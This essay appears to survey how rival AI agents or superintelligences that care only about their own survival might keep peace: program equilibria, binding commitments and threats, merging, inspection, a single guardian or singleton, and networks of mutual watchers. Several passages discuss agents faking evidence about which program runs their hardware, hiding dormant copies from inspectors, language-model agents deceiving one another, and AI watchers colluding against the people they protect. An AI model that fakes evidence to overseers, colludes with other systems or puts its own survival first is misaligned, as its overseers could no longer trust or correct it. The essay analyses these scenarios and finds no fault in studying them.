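*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the exact-copy program back to work in the 1980s. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect against it. Two minds that developed separately would have no chance of matching unless they first agreed on a program and both installed it.

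*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program that searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, provided its system of logic proves only true statements. Two such programs can cooperate, even though each has to prove something about the other that depends on what the other can prove about it.

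They do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system of logic can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X, and both programs find the proof. The 2016 paper extended the argument to programs that can search only through proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this kind of reasoning into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

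Another method is for each program to simulate the other. In a version that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, the program cooperates unconditionally in a small fraction of cases, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The unconditional cases stop the two from simulating each other for ever. If they make up 1 per cent of the total, the chain of simulations is about a hundred levels deep on average, and the program will cooperate with an agent that always attacks one time in a hundred. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation can't sustain every agreement that Tennenholtz's programs can, unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

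A long-term binding promise also makes peace safer. The nervous pair preferred war when they looked 1,000 years ahead, because each faced a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from the other. If a binding promise cut this yearly risk to 0.005 per cent, each agent would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years of peace. The promise would have to bind whatever each agent later became, including its copies and any new minds it built.

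The agents may not need full information about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only partial information about each other, and found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma increased with transparency. For the nervous pair looking 200 years ahead, a treacherous program would lose its advantage if the neighbour recognised it and struck too about one time in five. Results from real systems are more mixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that language-model agents have both cooperated and deceived in games where they could read each other's code.

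Agents that can bind themselves to keep the peace can also bind themselves to carry out threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship. Suppose an agent installs a program that will attack unless its neighbour gives up half its weapons. If the neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of surviving after giving them up and a 50 per cent chance in a war, it should give in. Both agents would rather make the demand than face it, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit at once, neither can back down, and they go to war.

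The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems compares this to two drivers heading towards each other, each of whom wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. Transparency could help, because an agent that watches its neighbour closely may catch it building a doomsday machine. But it could also hurt, because a driver has more reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

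### Merging into one agent

Two rivals could also end their rivalry by merging into one agent. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compared AIs to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Merged companies have to keep checking that their managers serve the owners. Two AIs could avoid this ongoing checking by building a third, designed to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and handing everything over to it. Dai thought a new mind would be much easier to check than an existing one, because both sides could watch it being built. He suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

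*values handshakes* gives reasons for superintelligences to prefer merging to war. Both might be able to predict who would win, which would make fighting pointless, and even the winner could be left too weak to resist a third party. The merged mind would weight each side's values according to that side's strength.

Handing over to a shared successor works well for agents that want something done and don't care who does it. If two such agents want different things built, each can shut down knowing that the successor will build some of both. This doesn't help an agent that wants only its own survival. Even a successor that wanted to keep that agent alive would be no use, because the agent would have to die to create it.

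Whether the agent has to die depends on what it counts as itself. If it identifies with its memories and plans, it might regard a successor that has them as a later stage of its own life. Den Otter, who thought that a scanned copy was somebody else, would presumably have refused to merge. Even if the agent accepts, a successor with the memories of both rivals has an equal claim to be each of them, and it may later edit or discard the parts it finds least useful.

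A cautious agent that cares only about survival would do better to combine its weapons with the other agent's but keep its mind separate. The two could build a machine that controls both arsenals and is designed to keep both agents alive. The weaker agent could still be at risk. Suppose the machine gives 60 per cent of the weight to the stronger agent's survival and 40 per cent to the weaker's. In an emergency with enough power to run only one of them, it will always save the stronger. The weaker agent might still accept this arrangement if such emergencies were rare, since its odds of surviving a war are worse.

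Equal weights don't entirely solve this. A machine that maximises the average would be indifferent between saving the first agent, saving the second and tossing a coin. The agents would probably want it to always toss the coin, but a standard maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible results. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai reached the related conclusion that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into one that is irrational by standard theory.

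### What an inspector would have to find

An agent could display a peaceful program while a different one controlled its weapons. A valid mathematical proof about the displayed program is valid whoever wrote it, and a simple checker can confirm it. But the agent could fake the evidence that this program is the one running on its hardware. Some people think superintelligences can't solve this problem, because a mind clever enough to prove its good intentions would be clever enough to fake the proof. That argument applies to the evidence about the hardware, but not to the mathematical proof.

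One answer is for each agent to rebuild itself from scratch while the other watches, then transfer its weapons to the new version. The agent that transfers first takes a risk. If they are building a single successor, they can reduce this risk by programming it to fight for the side that has handed over its weapons if the other refuses. They still have to inspect the materials, the tools and the inspection instruments.

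*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to hold an agent to a contract without inspecting its mind. The agent works inside a sealed system called the Airlock, which carries out an action only if the agent first supplies a proof that the action keeps the contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The AI can't prove that the hotel has the required rating, so the Airlock blocks the booking, whatever the AI's motive.

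The same method could guard a store of weapons. The two sides would have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each action does in the world. They would also need evidence that the Airlock is running the agreed software. Ciliberto and colleagues get this evidence through remote attestation, in which hardware certifies which program it is running. An enemy that made the hardware, or could secretly alter it, might be able to fake this evidence. The larger problem is that the Airlock controls only the actions that pass through it. A travel agent has no other way to spend the client's money, but a superintelligence might be able to make weapons in another factory that the Airlock doesn't control.

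Inspectors could know everything about one machine and still not know whether others exist. A hidden copy gives off heat while it is running, but it need not while dormant. If a mind takes 10¹⁷ bits to record, and each bit takes a hundred carbon atoms, the recording weighs about 0.2 milligrams. Inspectors could search a whole city and miss it. But a dormant copy can't attack by itself, so inspectors might do better to look for the machinery that would activate it and build its weapons.

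That machinery could be very small too. Under Drexler's assumptions, a single self-copying machine grows into a thousand tonnes of machines in 21 hours, so a war might start and end between daily inspections. Inspectors would have to watch continuously wherever there was enough matter and energy to build weapons, and might also have to look inside minds for designs that nobody had built yet.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare this with the inspection of nuclear weapons in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. Satellites can provide useful evidence of nuclear activity because it is large, but a few people could do dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology in a small laboratory. Inspectors would have to verify what was happening at the level of molecules. They point to the illegal drug trade as evidence that present surveillance can miss even large organisations.

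They prefer an automatic system that watches everything but reveals information only when someone breaks a rule that everybody agreed to in advance. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried something similar with a program called Thinthread, which kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect them of a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001. This kind of secrecy would be useful even to an agent that did not value privacy, because an inspector who published the location of the agent's shelters would help its neighbours target them.

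Newcomers are a further problem, because a new AI or a visitor from another star has promised nothing. The exact-copy program attacks every stranger by design. The proof-based program may cooperate with strangers, but it will attack any that it can't understand well enough. Humans would be especially vulnerable because they have no source code to show.

### The Sysop or total death

On a mailing list on 3 August 2001, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence defended the idea of a guardian, the AI overseer that Yudkowsky had proposed and called the Sysop, short for system operator. "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" he asked. He did not want to spend his life protecting himself from everyone who couldn't be trusted with nanotechnology and AI, and he thought the danger would grow as people became more powerful.

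Sandberg answered that "stable states are dead states". He imagined a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters happened but people invented ways to deal with them. He thought the choice Atkins offered rested on two debatable assumptions: that some technologies are instantly devastating, and that the only safe response is to let as few beings as possible use them.

His first objection to the Sysop was that this overseer couldn't recognise every threat. Some threats may be undecidable, meaning no finite amount of computation can establish whether they are dangerous. The Sysop would have to accept some of these risks or confine everyone to activities it could fully understand. Atkins replied that the Sysop could find out what anything it met did by simulating it, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop itself.

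Sandberg has the stronger argument. A simulation shows only what a program does during the simulation, and the program might do something terrible a day later. No general method can decide for every program whether it will ever do harm. An overseer can still be safe if it forbids anything whose owner can't prove it harmless, as the Airlock does. This would also forbid many harmless things, which was Sandberg's point. He objected to such limits because transhumanists wanted to explore without them, but a survival-only agent would gladly accept them if they kept it alive.

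Sandberg also thought the overseer would have to grow with the society it watched. To understand everyone, it would need to process about as much information as everyone else put together. Society would either have to stop growing or become part of a system that used most of its resources to monitor itself. Atkins thought the overseer only needed to be as intelligent as the most intelligent being under its protection. It could remember what it had already studied and send copies of itself to new places. He compared the cost to that of electricity or government.

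Atkins's answer works if most new things resemble old ones, but it works less well during a singularity, when the most capable minds may be inventing things the overseer has never seen. The overseer would have to keep pace with the fastest of these minds, and one that briefly got ahead might be able to attack it. An agent that cares only about survival would hardly mind the resources this takes, unless they were diverted from other protection, but it could die if the overseer fell behind.

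The last objection was that the overseer might come across something lethal while looking for threats, and everyone might die because it had kept them from spreading out. Atkins said that the overseer would warn everybody it could, and that it might give up its role if it found a better arrangement. Neither answer helps if the danger kills everyone before the overseer can respond.

Dispersal protects a species more than it protects any one member. Suppose people live in ten colonies, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being destroyed. The species has a one in ten billion chance of dying out, but a person who lives in only one colony still has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If the colonies instead shared a guardian with a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake that killed everyone, the risk of extinction would rise to 10 per cent, while each person's risk would stay the same. An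 agent that cares only about its own survival should therefore worry about losing dispersal mainly if it would have kept copies of itself in several colonies.

Atkins accepted that his plan needed as much justification as Sandberg's, and said he was eager to hear of something better. He didn't think surviving the nuclear age so far showed that people could survive when six billion individuals had far greater powers. Sandberg's idea that countermeasures would emerge after each disaster assumes that somebody is left to invent them. That is plausible for a large, scattered society, but much less so for a single planet on which one attack could kill everyone.

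### Singletons and safe first strikes

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gave a more general name to the kind of world Atkins wanted. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. A superintelligent machine in this role might be almost invisible in daily life, intervening only to keep people safe.

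Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. A singleton could prevent arms races, but if it turned bad, so would the whole civilisation. When a single state turns bad, its people can flee, its neighbours can intervene, and better societies provide an example to copy. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and good enough surveillance might let it last for ever.

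Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some technologies might make a civilisation's devastation almost certain unless it had far stronger policing or global government than exist today. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one that destroys the civilisation that draws it. He left open whether the hypothesis was true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

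In his best-known example, "easy nukes", anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Perhaps one person in a million would use it even if doing so brought great harm to themselves, and that would be enough to ruin civilisation. A population of survival-only agents would contain nobody like this. Such agents would fear easy nukes only if a killer could expect to get away with it, or if they suspected that some of their neighbours had other motives.

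In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, nuclear weapons are easier to destroy, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side attacked first would survive almost unharmed, and the other would be wiped out. Leaders with ordinary fears could start this war, because each side would have reason to fear that the other might attack first.

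Bostrom argues for global enforcement. Better policing inside each state would not solve the problem, and he thinks it might make states more capable of war. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and submit to inspections as intrusive as necessary, or it could keep some weapons itself in case a state tried to rebuild. It could respond to an attack even if the victim were dead. It could also stop preparations for an attack before anyone died, which retaliation cannot do.

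Bostrom doubts that states could create such an authority quickly in an emergency. During the Cold War, everyone could see the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. People could need protection from a dangerous technology within days of its discovery. He therefore sees a reason to build the necessary institutions in advance, though he doesn't claim it outweighs all other reasons.

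He lists many of the objections himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. One of his illustrations is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a collar of cameras and microphones while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned about the costs of relying too much on government.

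An agent that cared only about survival would accept a tyrant that locked it in a cell for a billion years, as long as the tyrant kept it alive. It would only care whether the tyrant had any reason to kill it. A guardian that cared only about its own survival might have one, because den Otter's argument for removing dangerous rivals would apply to it too, especially if its subjects were becoming more capable. The agents therefore need a guardian that, unlike them, wants others to live even when their deaths would make the guardian safer.

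The risk of error is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky gave a guardian a 30 per cent chance of working. If that is right, and a guardian that worked would be safe for ever, an agent whose neighbour had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing it each year should accept the guardian only if it was planning more than about 1,200 years ahead. If a working guardian could also fail in any given year, the agent would have to plan even further ahead. If the yearly chance of failure were above 0.1 per cent, the guardian would never be worth accepting.

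### Watchers that watch one another

Peterson and colleagues reject the search for a perfect ruler. They cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. Peterson and colleagues argue that if designers can control the first superintelligence well enough to make it benevolent, they can also prevent it from taking over. They would rather have many such systems, serving different people and checking one another.

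For physical weapons, they adopt Drexler's 1986 idea of an "active shield", a network of defensive machines spread through the environment. In their version, the machines watch one another as well as everybody else, and act at once against any that malfunction. They call the goal mutually assured survival. The network would be a guardian, since it would hold an effective monopoly of force, but no single mind would control it.

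Splitting a guardian's job among several watchers can make it much more reliable. Suppose a single watcher has a 10 per cent chance of going bad. With nine watchers, five of which must agree before they act, the chance that a bad majority takes control is about 0.09 per cent, as long as they fail independently. If all nine run the same software and it has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, the total risk rises above 1 per cent. Peterson and colleagues want an open design that everyone can inspect, which makes flaws easier to find but also encourages everyone to use the same design.

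The watchers might also conspire. Duclaux and colleagues study program equilibrium partly because AI systems meant to check one another could use the same methods to collude. If the watchers can read one another's code well enough to detect betrayal, they may also be able to make binding promises to each other against the people they protect. Hiding their code from one another would make such promises harder to make, but also make a bad watcher harder to catch.

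All sides would have to switch on the shield at the same time. Engineers could probably simulate advanced nanotechnology before anyone could build it, and Drexler hoped they would use this interval to design defences. Peterson and colleagues admit that the same designs would help an attacker. One side might be ready first and strike, or strike because it feared the others would. "We see no simple answer to this challenge," they write.

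Drexler has since proposed using AI systems with limited abilities to build defences before anyone has a superintelligence that could attack. The systems would do engineering and planning, and test each design against simulated enemies. Defenders would move first, gather enormous resources, and restrict what later attackers could obtain. More powerful minds could then plan whatever they liked but would be unable to do much harm. Bostrom supports the similar principle of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but he notes that it offers no lasting solution if destruction remains easier than protection even once technology is mature.

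That seems true of physical attack on a shared planet, so Drexler's plan depends heavily on keeping materials and factories away from attackers. The defenders would have to control a large share of the world's industry, and their neighbours would see a growing force that might turn against them. The plan could also fail if a less careful group built a general superintelligence first, or if the defences took years to build. It would still clearly appeal to a frightened agent, because it doesn't require every mind that anyone builds later to be good.

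### What must a survival-only agent trust?

| Remedy | What the agent must trust | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in code | The code it has read controls all of its neighbour's weapons and copies, and will go on doing so. | A neighbour it had stopped fearing attacks by surprise. |
| Merging | The successor is the same agent in the sense it cares about, or will keep it alive. | It has given up its weapons, and perhaps its life, to help somebody else. |
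| Single guardian | One mind has the right aims, makes no fatal mistake and stays ahead of everyone. | No other power is strong enough to help. |
| Many watchers | Most of them will not fail or conspire together. | The watchers become a hostile guardian. |
| Defences built in advance | The builders will not use their lead to attack, and have foreseen the important weapons. | It faces an enemy with most of the world's industry, or a weapon that gets through. |

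The choice between binding promises and a common guardian depends heavily on the number of neighbours. Suppose each promise has a 99 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, and a broken one is fatal. An agent then has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with one neighbour, about 90 per cent with ten, and about 37 per cent with a hundred. A guardian with a 90 per cent chance of being safe is therefore worse than promises among a few agents but much better among a hundred. Each newcomer strengthens the case for a guardian, because it requires another promise.

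But the agents have to build the guardian before it can protect them. Dai described a version of this problem in 2008. Minds that couldn't merge might agree to change their goals and have a trusted third party check that they had done so, but once only two groups were left, there would be no third party. Those two would have to rely on a promise to each other at least until their guardian was working. A promise that has to last a year is easier to keep than a permanent one, but the temptation to break it would be greatest during that year, because whoever seized the half-built guardian could rule or kill everyone else.
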